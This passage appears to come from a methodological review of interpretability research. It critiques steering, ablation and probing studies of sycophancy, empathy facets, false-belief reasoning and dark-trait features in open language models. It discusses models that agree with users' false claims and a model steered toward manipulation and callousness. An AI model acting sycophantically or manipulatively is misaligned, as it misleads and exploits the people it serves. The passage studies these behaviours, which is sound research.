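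A first check needs only the published data from the nine datasets. As in the crossed design for Tom's story, the researcher would compute the agreement direction twice, once from false claims and once from true ones, so that the truth of the claim cancels. If the cosine between the two directions is close to 1 after correcting for noise, a single agreement feature is enough to explain the angles. A lower cosine would not by itself show two agreement mechanisms, because the accuracy of the reply does not cancel. To estimate the accuracy direction separately, the researcher could compare right and wrong replies to questions where the user gives no opinion.

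The steering test needs questions that the model can answer correctly, but where its agreement can rise or fall. For false claims, the user could press harder until the model agrees about half the time. For true claims, a second speaker could insist on a wrong answer until the model agrees with the user about half the time. The researcher would then remove the accuracy direction from the sycophantic one, steer with the remainder, and measure the log-odds of agreement. Steering should shift agreement with true and false claims by similar amounts if the model has one agreement mechanism, and shift agreement with false claims much more if it has two.

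The same conversations could test the attention heads that Chen and colleagues found in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Silencing a small set of early heads greatly reduced agreement with wrong opinions but barely changed accuracy on questions without an opinion. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the heads also carry correct opinions. If silencing them also makes the model less likely to side with a correct user over a mistaken second speaker, then both kinds of agreement depend at least partly on these heads.

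## Steering and ablating empathy and theory-of-mind directions

In the main sycophancy experiment, agreement with true claims could not rise because it was already at its maximum. Steering studies of empathy have a related problem, because some of the available empathy scores hardly differ even between clearly different replies.

### Two facets of empathy in three models

Jisun used EPITOME, a collection of online peer-support exchanges. Human annotators rated each reply from 0 to 2 on emotional reactions, on interpretations of the other person's experience, and on explorations, which are questions that invite the person to say more. Resonance, the affective facet, corresponds to emotional reactions, and Recognition, the cognitive facet, to interpretations. For each facet, Jisun ran 100 exchanges rated 2 and 100 rated 0 through Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b and Qwen2.5-7B, and took the difference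 in mean activations at the last token.

Such a direction might only reflect surface wording. To check this, Jisun used a separate small model to embed each text, reduced the embedding to a single surface score, and subtracted from the probe's scores whatever the surface score could predict. On held-out texts, the two classes were 1.33 to 2.32 standard deviations apart before the subtraction and 0.67 to 1.10 afterwards. The range after subtraction corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.68 to 0.78 if the scores are Gaussian. The surface score therefore doesn't explain all of the separation, but the rest could still come from surface features that a single number misses. Jisun steered with the original difference in means, which may still include surface features.

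The directions for the two facets were nearly perpendicular in Llama but substantially opposed in Gemma. Jisun treats this difference as purely descriptive, which seems right because each facet had its own sample of exchanges, with no attempt to balance the other facet. If replies that interpret a person's experience tend to contain less sympathy, the two directions could oppose each other even in a model that handles the facets independently.

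Jisun then added each direction while the models replied to 40 emotional and 10 neutral prompts. A classifier trained on the EPITOME ratings scored the replies from 0 to 2 on each facet. The table shows the change in score from no steering to the strongest setting. For Recognition in Gemma, it uses half that strength because the strongest setting made the text incoherent.

| Model | Direction added | Affective score | Cognitive score |
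|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Resonance | +0.29 | -0.12 |
| | Recognition | -0.09 | -0.13 |
| Llama | Resonance | +0.11 | -0.22 |
| | Recognition | -0.07 | -0.11 |
| Gemma | Resonance | +0.05 | -0.03 |
| | Recognition | +0.04 | -0.15 |

The natural gap between replies to emotional and neutral prompts was 1.10 to 1.39 points on the affective scale. The gains from Resonance were 26% of that gap in Qwen, 8% in Llama and 4% in Gemma. Jisun notes that Cadile's empathy direction also steered some models much better than others.

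The result for Qwen is the most convincing. The gain was about five standard deviations above the average for 12 random directions of the same length, and scores from one of the two language models used as judges also rose. In Llama, the gain appeared only when Jisun steered at layer 10, where the classes were furthest apart before the surface correction, and it vanished at layer 5, the best layer after the correction. The Resonance direction also lowered Llama's cognitive score by twice as much as it raised the affective one, so it is hard to call this selective control of affective empathy.

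The classifier learned from the same kind of ratings that defined the directions, so it may give high scores to emotional vocabulary that a reader would not find empathetic. Six volunteers were supposed to check this, but they failed a preliminary test in which they had to pick the warmer of two replies that Jisun had written to differ in warmth. They were right in 23 of 42 choices, which is close to guessing.

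### Why the flat cognitive result is not a null

Adding the Recognition direction did not raise the cognitive score in any model. The small decreases in the table were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, so Jisun describes the result as flat. A flat result is evidence that the direction has no influence on cognitive empathy only if such an influence would have changed the score.

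Jisun first tested this by comparing replies to emotional prompts with replies to neutral ones, which ought to differ a lot. The cognitive classifier separated them by 0.62 standard deviations in Llama, 0.67 in Gemma and 0.00 in Qwen, compared with at least 3.1 for the affective classifier. The two language-model judges also agreed poorly about cognitive empathy, with scores of 0.24 in Llama, 0.44 in Gemma and -0.02 in Qwen, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

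The second test used differences of the size that steering might produce. Jisun wrote 16 pairs of sympathetic replies, matched in warmth. In each pair, one reply described the person's particular experience and the other acknowledged it only in general terms. The cognitive classifier scored the more specific reply higher in 11 pairs, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.16). One likely reason is that the classifier never predicted a rating of 1, the middle of its scale, on any of 617 test items.

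Jisun therefore calls the effect of adding Recognition unmeasurable. "Inconclusive" may be more accurate, because 16 pairs are too few to show that the classifier is insensitive. The average difference within the pairs was 0.38 standard deviations, and a test with 16 pairs would detect a real difference of that size only about 30% of the time. The steering experiment had 50 prompts and would have detected it about 75% of the time, if steered replies vary as much as the handwritten ones. So a moderately large effect would probably have shown up in Llama or Gemma, but a small one could easily have been missed.

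### Removing Recognition from Gemma

Ablation can show a larger effect when replies are already empathetic, because their scores have room to fall. Jisun removed each direction from the residual stream at every layer and token, and compared the results with those from removing random directions. There was no detectable difference in Llama or Qwen, but with 15 prompts, the test could only have detected a change of about one point or more on the judges' 7-point scale.

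In Gemma, removing Recognition lowered one judge's cognitive rating by 0.40 points and its affective rating by 0.24 over 50 prompts. It also shortened the replies from about 100 words to 66, and this judge rated longer replies higher. After adjustment for length, the fall in the cognitive rating was only 0.13 and no longer significant. The classifier reads only the first 64 tokens, so extra length should affect its scores less. The classifier's cognitive score fell from 0.31 to 0.11, and the adjusted fall was still 0.19 (interval 0.03 to 0.35).

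Something along this direction therefore seems necessary for Gemma to write replies that score well on cognitive empathy. It is less clear whether the effect is specific to cognitive empathy, because the classifier's affective score stayed at its ceiling, where a modest loss of warmth might not register. The direction also came from layer 40 of 42, but Jisun removed it from every earlier layer too, where it may represent something else.

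### Reading and replying

The Recognition directions described so far come from exchanges the model read. Since steering acts on what the model writes, a direction taken from its own replies might work better. To fit one, Jisun had each model reply to 50 exchanges rated high for Recognition and 50 rated low, and averaged the activations over the reply tokens. This is the second Recognition direction mentioned earlier, whose cosine with the reading direction was only 0.13 to 0.20. Steering with it had no large effect either.

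The difference in tokens could explain the low cosine, but so could the choice of texts. The reading direction contrasts human replies that do and do not show understanding. For the replying direction, the model was always told to act as an empathetic counsellor, and nobody checked whether its replies to the two sets differed in empathy. They may have been equally understanding, in which case the difference in means would mostly reflect topic and noise. The replying direction also came from half as many texts. A better test would rate the model's own replies and contrast those with high and low ratings. Until someone does this, the low cosine isn't good evidence that models represent understanding separately when they read and when they write.

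### A second study of the same facets

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, used the same ratings but got a different result for the cognitive facet. They computed the difference in means at the last token of the human reply and added it at layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. At double strength, the cognitive direction raised the classifier's cognitive score by 1.08 in Llama, 0.47 in Qwen and 1.36 in Mistral.

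A language-model judge's cognitive ratings for the same replies changed little, by +0.065, -0.005 and +0.15. They had started at 1.75 or higher out of 2, so they had little room to rise. Either the direction made the replies more understanding and the ratings could not show it, or it added phrases that the classifier counts as interpretation. The two studies also used different layers, steering strengths and prompts, and any of these differences could explain why only one study found an effect.

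Ha and colleagues also measured every direction's effect on every facet, and the side effects differed between models. In Qwen, the cognitive direction raised the cognitive score by 0.16 but also lowered the affective score by 0.105, while the affective direction left the cognitive score unchanged. In Mistral, the affective direction lowered the cognitive score by 0.08, while the cognitive direction barely changed the affective score. Testing only one of the two directions would therefore have made it look selective in one model and unselective in the other.

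They then tried to isolate each direction by subtracting the part that the other two could account for. The cosine between the affective and cognitive directions in Llama went from -0.29 to +0.29, and the other pairs with a sizeable negative cosine flipped in the same way. These flips are not evidence about the model, because subtracting from each of two unit vectors its component along the other always changes their cosine from $c$ to $-c$.

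### Steering belief and reading emotion

Chulo and Joshi used steering to raise Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. They attributed the gain to emotional processing because probe readings for emotional processing also rose.

Chulo and Joshi defined 45 "cognitive actions", such as perceiving emotions, questioning and generating hypotheses. For each action, they used Gemma to generate 700 short first-person examples and trained a linear probe on them. They then counted the layers between 10 and 20 at which each probe detected its action, with and without steering. The paper gives the average increase for perceiving emotions as 2.23 layers in one place and 1.73 in another.

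Some of this increase follows from arithmetic. Let $w_B$ and $b_B$ be the weights and constant of an emotion probe at the layer where the researcher adds a belief vector $v$. The probe's score after steering is

$$w_B\cdot(h+\alpha v)+b_B=(w_B\cdot h+b_B)+\alpha\,w_B\cdot v$$

At this layer, the emotion probe's score changes by exactly $\alpha\,w_B\cdot v$ for every text, whether or not the model's answer improves. The researcher could have calculated this change without running the model, since $w_B\cdot v$ is the cosine between the two vectors times their lengths. A rise in the score shows only that the belief vector and the probe's weights point partly the same way, so it has all the problems of using angles as evidence, including shared format and correlated training texts.

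Later layers can add real information. The residual stream carries $\alpha v$ forward, and the layers in between also respond to it. At a later layer the total change in the activation is $\alpha v+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the model's response, and the change in that layer's probe score is

$$\alpha\,w_B\cdot v+w_B\cdot\Delta$$

Only the second term reflects anything the model computed, and a researcher can obtain it by subtracting the first. Chulo and Joshi trained steering vectors for layers 14 to 30. If they also steered at those layers, every probe reading from layer 14 to layer 20 includes the vectors added up to that point, so their counts mix the two terms.

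Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the model scored below that both before and after steering. Steering corrected 217 wrong answers and spoiled 75 right ones, for a net gain of 142. It changed 32% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones. Switching 23% of all answers at random would have produced a net gain of about 81, because there were twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Over half of the improvement could therefore come from random changes to the answers of a model that was usually wrong.

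Every test question was about a false belief, so the improvement might also come with lower accuracy on true beliefs. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a "think" vector, the difference between stories that state a character's belief and matching stories that do not. Adding this vector to the stories without a stated belief raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. Such a vector may only make the model more likely to answer that a character is wrong.

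To test whether emotional processing matters, Chulo and Joshi could steer with random vectors of the same length and see how often the emotion readings change as much. They could also compare how much the readings changed for answers that steering corrected and for wrong answers it didn't correct. The steering vector directly adds the same amount to the readings in both groups, so any difference would have to come from the model's response. Finally, they could hold the emotion readings at their unsteered values at every layer from the steered one onwards. If accuracy still rose by as much, the gain would not depend on what the emotion probes measure.

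### Amplifying dark traits

People high in the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy tend to understand what others feel without sharing it. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) report the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B after steering it towards these traits.

They steered with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large fixed set:

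$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is called a feature, and $f_i(h)$ is how active it is. To find relevant features, Berg and Lulla had the model respond to 140 questionnaire items, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one, and looked for the features whose activity differed most between the two. They amplified three, labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

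On 12 invented situations, scored from 1 (kind) to 5 (dark), the average score rose from 1.38 to 2.15. On a standard empathy questionnaire, callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73 and enjoyment of others' suffering rose from 1.25 to 2.33. Cognitive empathy fell from 3.92 to 3.50, though Berg and Lulla describe it as intact.

It would be fairer to describe cognitive empathy as "less affected". The paper reports the change in behaviour as 10.62 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is the variation between five repeated runs of the same test. By that measure, cognitive empathy also fell by about 10 standard deviations. In points on the scale, however, it fell much less than callousness rose, so there is some dissociation between the two.

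A more serious problem is that the questionnaire asks the model how well it reads other people's emotions without testing this ability. Such self-reports may not match behaviour. In the same study, three other features, which Berg and Lulla chose by their labels, raised the model's self-reported dark traits from 2.56 to 2.96 but did not make its choices in the 12 situations any darker. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) likewise found that the directions that changed a model's reported attitude to risk differed from those that changed its behaviour. The steered model could therefore have lost some ability to recognise emotions while still rating itself highly. Asking it what characters in stories feel would have tested this directly.

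The claim that deception was unaffected has mixed support. In a game where the model could lie to another player, its answers were the same in every condition, even when a system prompt told it to be deeply Machiavellian. That prompt pushed nearly everything else close to the maximum, so the game seems unable to detect a change. Two of the 12 situations, letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a defect in a car, provide better evidence. Both stayed at 1 under steering, although their scores can rise. With the Machiavellian prompt, the average over all 12 situations was 4.83, so each of these two must have scored at least 3. But letting a profitable misunderstanding continue, which many people would call deceptive, was classified as exploitation, and its score rose from 2.0 to 3.6.

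The three features come from a sparse autoencoder, which limits what the result can show about separability. The autoencoder has to divide activations into many pieces in order to rebuild them, so the features were separate vectors before anyone asked about dark traits. They had somewhat different effects, but pieces of a single mechanism could have different effects too. The individual effects were 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32, which add up to 0.85, more than the combined effect of 0.77. Berg and Lulla report instead that the combined effect exceeded the sum, and they take this as a sign of interaction.

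None of the three features represents cognitive or affective empathy. The experiment shows that one intervention affects some empathy scores more than others. It doesn't include an intervention that changes cognitive empathy without changing affective empathy, or a comparison with random features.

### Different vectors with similar effects

Even if a researcher finds a direction that changes only a model's affective empathy, it may not be the direction the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that infinitely many vectors would have the same effect.

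Their proof starts from a linear approximation. A model's logits are the scores from which it computes the probability of each next token. If steering is weak, adding $\alpha v$ changes them by about $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ records how each logit responds to each unit. Now take any vector $n$ that has no effect on the logits, so that $Jn=0$. Then

$$J(v+n)=Jv+Jn=Jv$$

and $v+n$ steers exactly as $v$ does. This matters for angles because the ineffective part can be long. If two vectors share an effective part of length 1, and each also has an ineffective part of length 3 at right angles to everything else, their cosine is 0.1 although they steer identically.

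The proof requires that ineffective vectors exist, but there may be no vector with exactly zero effect, because $J$ has more rows than columns (the vocabulary is larger than the number of units). $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, and $n$ would have to be ineffective for all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated that most of the space is ineffective from how activations vary over 200 prompts. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so most of a space with thousands of dimensions would appear ineffective in any model. They acknowledge that they did not verify that these are the dimensions that have no effect on the logits.

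They also tested five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector changed a classifier's score for the trait by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sum still contains the whole original vector. We would expect it to steer the same way unless the random part interfered.

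Changes in the logits suggest that the added vectors had a substantial effect. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector shifted the logits 85% to 105% as much as the steering itself had. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this shift was smaller than the one from replacing the steering vector with a random one, at 0.67 to 0.73 times the size. Lengths alone would give about that ratio, because adding a perpendicular vector of length $L$ moves the activation by $L$, while swapping the steering vector for a random one moves it by $\sqrt2L$, and $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. In Llama the ratios were 0.47 to 0.68, so the perpendicular vectors may have had somewhat less effect there than their length would suggest.

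Their comparison of two fitting methods is closer to what researchers do in practice. For each trait, they compared the difference in means with the direction of greatest variation in the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from -0.54 to +0.32, yet replies steered with the two vectors differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in trait score. However, the comparison does not include the score without steering, so two vectors that both have little effect would also appear equivalent.

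Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for 36 kinds of behaviour in Llama-2-7B-Chat from seven types of prompt. Different prompts produced vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well. So even if the strict theorem does not apply, two vectors can be separated by a wide angle and still have similar effects on behaviour. It is safer to infer that two vectors differ because their effects differ, since vectors with reliably different effects at the same strength can't be the same vector.

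### Right angles in later layers

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, showed that intervening on one direction can affect another even when the two are orthogonal. If an emotion probe's weights are orthogonal to a belief vector, only the first term of the later-layer equation is zero. The response $\Delta$ can still change the probe's score, as when the model infers Tom's distress from his belief.

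Steering can also have side effects that arise through the text the model generates. Ha and colleagues found that the directions for emotional reactions and explorations had a cosine of only 0.08 in Llama, yet steering towards explorations lowered the score for emotional reactions by 0.225. They suggest that the added questions took up space in the reply that would otherwise have gone to sympathy.

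Steering towards one behaviour can also bring out another, and making the two vectors perpendicular does not reliably prevent this. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes a case where the second behaviour still appeared at rates of up to 80% after its direction was removed from the steering vector at every layer.

In other cases, the angle between two directions predicts side effects well. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also raised its estimate of a related emotion, anger, and these effects were larger between emotions with similar representations. In *PERSONA* (2026), however, the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a similarity of 0.60, but steering with the nervousness vector mainly changed nervousness. A high cosine between two directions is therefore a reason to look for side effects, but measuring them requires steering.

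### What a selective result has to include

To claim selective control over Tom's belief and distress, a researcher has to measure how each of the two directions affects both what the model writes about his belief and what it writes about his feelings. Reporting only each direction's effect on its own concept can be very misleading. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), a vector for persistence changed a measure of persistence by 0.52 standard deviations and a measure of autonomy by 1.29. All five of the study's trait vectors mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential.

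The four effects should be kept separate rather than combined into a single selectivity score. In Jisun's results for Llama, Resonance has a main effect of 0.11 and a side effect of −0.22 on cognitive empathy. Subtracting the side effect from the main effect gives 0.33, so the loss of cognitive empathy would make the direction look more selective. A weak vector has few side effects, so the researcher should also compare the two directions at strengths that change their own concepts by similar amounts.

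A selective result also needs a comparison with random directions of the same length as the fitted vector, because longer vectors change the text more. When Jisun matched the lengths, random directions changed the replies about as much as the Recognition direction did. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random directions, and Jisun used 12. Directions for unrelated concepts, such as the hat direction, are a stricter comparison because a model may respond more to any meaningful direction than to a random one.

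Finally, each measure must be able to detect a change of the relevant size and direction. A researcher can check this with pairs of replies that are known to differ by a realistic amount, as Jisun tried to do for cognitive empathy. A report of no side effect should also include a confidence interval. Suppose steering towards distress changes the model's account of Tom's feelings by 10 points and its account of his belief by 1 point. If the interval for the change in belief runs from -8 to 10, a side effect as large as the main effect remains possible. An interval from -1 to 3 would be good evidence of selective control in that direction.

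## Tests that locate units and trace circuits

Even perfectly selective steering would not show whether separate parts of a model compute Tom's belief and his distress, because the same components can produce two perpendicular directions. Suppose the belief direction is (1, 0) and the distress direction is (0, 1), while component A writes along (1, 1) and component B along (1, -1). When both have a strength of 0.5, they add up to (1, 0), which represents a false belief without distress. When A has a strength of 0.5 and B has a strength of -0.5, they add up to (0, 1), which represents distress without a false belief. Each concept therefore needs both components, and silencing A in the first case leaves (0.5, -0.5), which halves the belief signal and falsely indicates calm.

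Separate mechanisms can also write along the same direction, so a researcher has to find the model components that perform the computation and intervene on them to count the mechanisms.

### Tasks borrowed from brain imaging

Tsvilodub and colleagues tried this for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which is the understanding of implied or non-literal meaning such as irony. The two abilities are specialised if a model uses different mechanisms for them, and integrated if they share a substantial part of their mechanisms.

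They first gave 48 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. The correlation between a model's average scores in the two areas was 0.68. Some correlation is unsurprising, since better models tend to be better at most things. Theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language benchmarks did, one on grammar and one on whether one sentence follows from another, but a test of some other ability, such as solving arithmetic word problems, might have predicted them just as well.

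For evidence about mechanisms, they adapted the localizer, a method for finding brain regions by comparing a task that needs an ability with a similar task that doesn't. They built four suites of such tasks from brain-imaging studies of theory of mind, covering false beliefs, communicative intent, economic games and moral responsibility. GPT-5 wrote 1,400 new items. In one economic game, a glitch turns Nora's fair offer into 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The target question asks what Ben believes about the offer, and the control question asks how much money he will have.

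They recorded each unit's value at the last token before the answer and computed a t-statistic:

$$t=\frac{\bar x_{\text{target}}-\bar x_{\text{control}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{target}}/n_{\text{target}}+s^2_{\text{control}}/n_{\text{control}}}}$$

Here $\bar x$ is the unit's mean over the items of one type, $s^2$ its variance and $n$ the number of items. For suites with exactly paired items, they used a paired version. They kept the significant units with the largest absolute $t$, up to 1% of all units. A stricter version required the difference to hold for every pairing of a target condition with a control condition. With this version and combinations of suites, they had eight localizers.

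They then set the selected units to zero in 20 models and repeated the tests. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units with the smallest absolute $t$. The table gives the results averaged over all models and localizers. Larger numbers mean a larger loss of accuracy.

| Loss from silencing theory-of-mind units | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind, compared with the intact model | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
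| Theory of mind, compared with silencing control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Pragmatics, compared with the intact model | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Pragmatics, compared with silencing control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| General language, compared with the intact model | 0.13 | -0.10 to 0.35 |
| Pragmatics, compared with general language | 0.17 | -0.07 to 0.41 |

Tsvilodub and colleagues favour integration over specialisation because silencing units found with theory-of-mind tasks also impaired performance on pragmatics, and did so more than silencing control units. If those units were specialised for theory of mind, silencing them should not have affected pragmatics.

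However, most of the loss was not specific to the selected units. If the estimates can be subtracted from each other, silencing the control units alone reduced theory-of-mind performance by about 0.25 - 0.06 = 0.19, roughly three quarters of the total. The estimates are probably in log-odds, the usual scale for this type of regression, which would make the specific part, 0.06, only about 1.5 percentage points for a model with 60% accuracy. The general loss may be large partly because silencing sets units to zero, an unusual value for many of them. Replacing each unit's value with its average would disrupt the model less.

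The results also don't show that the units matter more for pragmatics than for language in general, because the interval for that comparison includes zero. Only for two suites, false beliefs and economic games, did silencing the units cause a clearly larger loss than silencing their control units. Silencing the economic-games units also reduced general language scores. The communicative-intent suite should be the most relevant to pragmatics, but silencing its units did not have the predicted effect, which Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling.

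Even the units found with false beliefs may not be specific to minds. Silencing them harmed entity tracking, which means following where objects are and what state they are in, about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. Tom's story also requires entity tracking, because a model has to know that the keys are now in the drawer. The shared units could therefore be for following objects through a text rather than for reasoning about mental states.

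Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. They note that the conclusion depends on whether their datasets measure the intended abilities, that nobody has validated the new items with brain scans, and that silencing units gives only a coarse picture of a model's organisation.

A researcher could apply the same method to belief and distress, using the four crossed versions of Tom's story to find one set of units for each. The researcher would then silence each set separately and measure both abilities each time. Separate modules would produce a double dissociation, as in the patients with brain damage. As with steering, units found with an unrelated contrast would be a stricter control than units that respond to nothing in the stories.

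### Units depend on the coordinates

Researchers sometimes compare two abilities by identifying a set of units for each and counting the units that appear in both. If each set contains 1% of all units, two random sets share about 1% of their members. The overlap also depends on the coordinates used to represent the model's activations, so a larger overlap may not mean that the abilities share a mechanism.

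Take belief as (1, 0) and distress as (0, 1), so that each uses one unit and they share none. Rotating the space by 45 degrees turns the directions into about (0.71, 0.71) and (-0.71, 0.71), and both now use both units. The overlap has gone from none to complete, but the angle is still 90 degrees. For any rotation $Q$,

$$(Qu)\cdot(Qv)=u^\top Q^\top Qv=u\cdot v$$

so rotations preserve lengths and angles.

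Tsvilodub and colleagues' localizer selected units from the residual stream, the output of each layer. In models such as Llama and Qwen, one can rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it so that every output of the model stays the same. The localizer would then select different units, even though the model behaves identically. The axes aren't entirely arbitrary in practice, since training can leave a few units with much larger values than the rest. The units inside a layer's feed-forward network are more plausibly natural parts of the model, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit's value separately.

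An angle therefore depends less on the choice of coordinates than a count of shared units does, although more general transformations can change it, as in the earlier example of the causal inner product.

### What a character believes and what is true

A model that follows Tom's story has to represent both where Tom thinks the keys are and where they really are. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for both kinds of representation in Mistral-7B-Instruct, using stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The story is followed by a statement about which milk is in the pitcher. The statement has one label for whether it is true from Noor's point of view and another for whether it is true for an all-knowing reader. The four combinations of labels are equally common, so the labels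 are uncorrelated, as in a crossed design.

Probes on many attention heads could predict the all-knowing reader's label. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's label no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Zhu and colleagues treat the reader's view as the model's own belief. This is an interpretation, because the label is based only on the facts of the story.

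They then steered the most informative heads and tested the model on questions about the character's beliefs. The table shows the proportion of questions Mistral answered correctly.

| Steering direction | True belief | False belief | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Away from "true in fact" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
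| Towards "true for the character but false in fact" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Steering along the direction for the character's belief had almost no effect, even though probes could read that belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal for the facts overpowered it. The joint direction worked much better, but perhaps partly because it made the model more likely to treat the character as mistaken. If the model answers with the facts whenever a noisy signal passes a threshold, the scores imply that steering widened the gap between true-belief and false-belief stories only from 1.2 to 1.45 standard deviations, and that most of the improvement came from moving the threshold. In DeepSeek-7B, the joint direction raised false-belief accuracy from 0.47 to 0.74 but lowered true-belief accuracy from 0.73 to 0.63, and the proportion with both correct barely changed.

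*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the probing to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. Probes decoded the facts easily in every model, with 95% accuracy even in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. The character's belief was harder to decode, with accuracy reaching about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B, and the probes usually needed activations from the middle layers. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 29 points in Llama-2-7B but made little difference in Llama-2-70B.

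Such high accuracy in a tiny model suggests that a simple cue, such as whether the statement names the milk mentioned last, may predict the label for the facts. Bortoletto and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain their results, because probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance. This control shows that the probes weren't merely memorising, but it doesn't show that they detected beliefs. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything in the text, so a probe that relied on the words "does not see" would also fall to chance.

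The prompt also affected how accurately probes read the character's belief. Adding ten random tokens before the statement, or adding an irrelevant second statement, lowered accuracy, while stating the character's initial belief raised it. Probes for the facts stayed at about 95% accuracy or higher.

Steering again improved the answers, raising the proportion of stories with both questions correct from 47% to 91% in Llama-2-13B-chat. Accuracy rose on true beliefs as well as false ones, so a tendency to call characters mistaken can't explain the gain. However, Bortoletto and colleagues built the vector from pairs of right and wrong completions, so it may represent choosing the right answer in this format instead of taking another person's perspective.

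### One store with two ways of reading it

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) argue in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* that a model holds values such as "blue" in the same form for a character's belief and for the facts. On their account, a separate signal at the question determines whether the model reads out the character's value or the real one. If they are right, separate directions for belief and the facts need not mean that the model keeps the two in separate stores.

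Their stories have the form "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". To find what controls the answer, they ran the model on a second text with a different colour and copied part of its activation into the first run:

$$h' = h + PP^\top(h_{\text{donor}}-h)$$

The columns of $P$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span a small subspace. Training adjusts this subspace, but not the model, so that the swap changes the answer to the donor's colour. Steele and colleagues call the resulting subspace the value slot.

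A slot trained on questions about belief also controlled answers about reality, and vice versa. Its effect on the other kind of question was 95% as large as its effect on the kind it was trained on in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. In these models, largely the same subspace controls the value for beliefs and for facts.

Steele and colleagues found the distinction by intervening on the last token of the question. They copied in a small subspace from a donor text about another object in another colour. When the donor text was about belief, the model answered with the colour Anna believed the object to be in the original story, and when it was about reality, the model answered with the object's true colour. This happened in every case. The donor's colour never appeared, as it should have if the subspace carried a value. They call these subspaces routers.

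In the three main models, each router's effect on the other's task was at most 16% of its effect on its own task. Steele and colleagues describe the routers as nearly orthogonal, with a largest cosine of 0.19 to 0.28. Random eight-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions would have a largest cosine of about 0.09, so the routers overlap more than they would by chance, and the interventions are better evidence of separation than the cosines.

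Ablation, which doesn't depend on swapping in activations from another text, supports the same conclusion. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced correct belief answers from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router reduced correct reality answers from 100% to 2%. Removing the other question's router or a random subspace changed almost nothing. This is a double dissociation between two ways of reading a value.

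The study also gives an example of two processes that write to the same place. A model can take Anna's belief directly from the text or infer it from what she saw. Changing what a character saw reversed the inferred belief in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B but left stated beliefs unchanged. Yet in the base models, a subspace trained on either kind of belief controlled the other at 74% to 97% of its own range. The two subspaces shared only about three dimensions, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.59, so the angles alone would have understated how well each could substitute for the other.

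It is less clear that the slot stores beliefs and facts. Steele and colleagues say they made the swap at the answer token. A subspace there might hold the word the model is about to write, which any two questions about a colour would share. They found similar transfer in Qwen2.5-7B at five layers, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model, and the upcoming word seems a less likely explanation at the earliest of these. Asking about Anna's favourite colour would be a useful control. If the same subspace also controlled that answer, it would be a general store for colours or a signal for the next word.

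The stories are also short templates with a few colours. Nobody has yet identified the attention heads that write or read the routers. One further control failed in Qwen, where copying a belief signal into a question already about belief partly disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues attribute this to slightly unusual activations in the donor texts.

These findings are consistent with the probe results. Steele and colleagues trained a probe on the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it classified them as coming from the belief clause or the reality clause with 100% accuracy. Information distinguishing the clauses was therefore present at the colour words, although the value slot didn't use it to separate the two. Since the probe was already perfect at layer 1, it may have relied on nearby words such as "believes".

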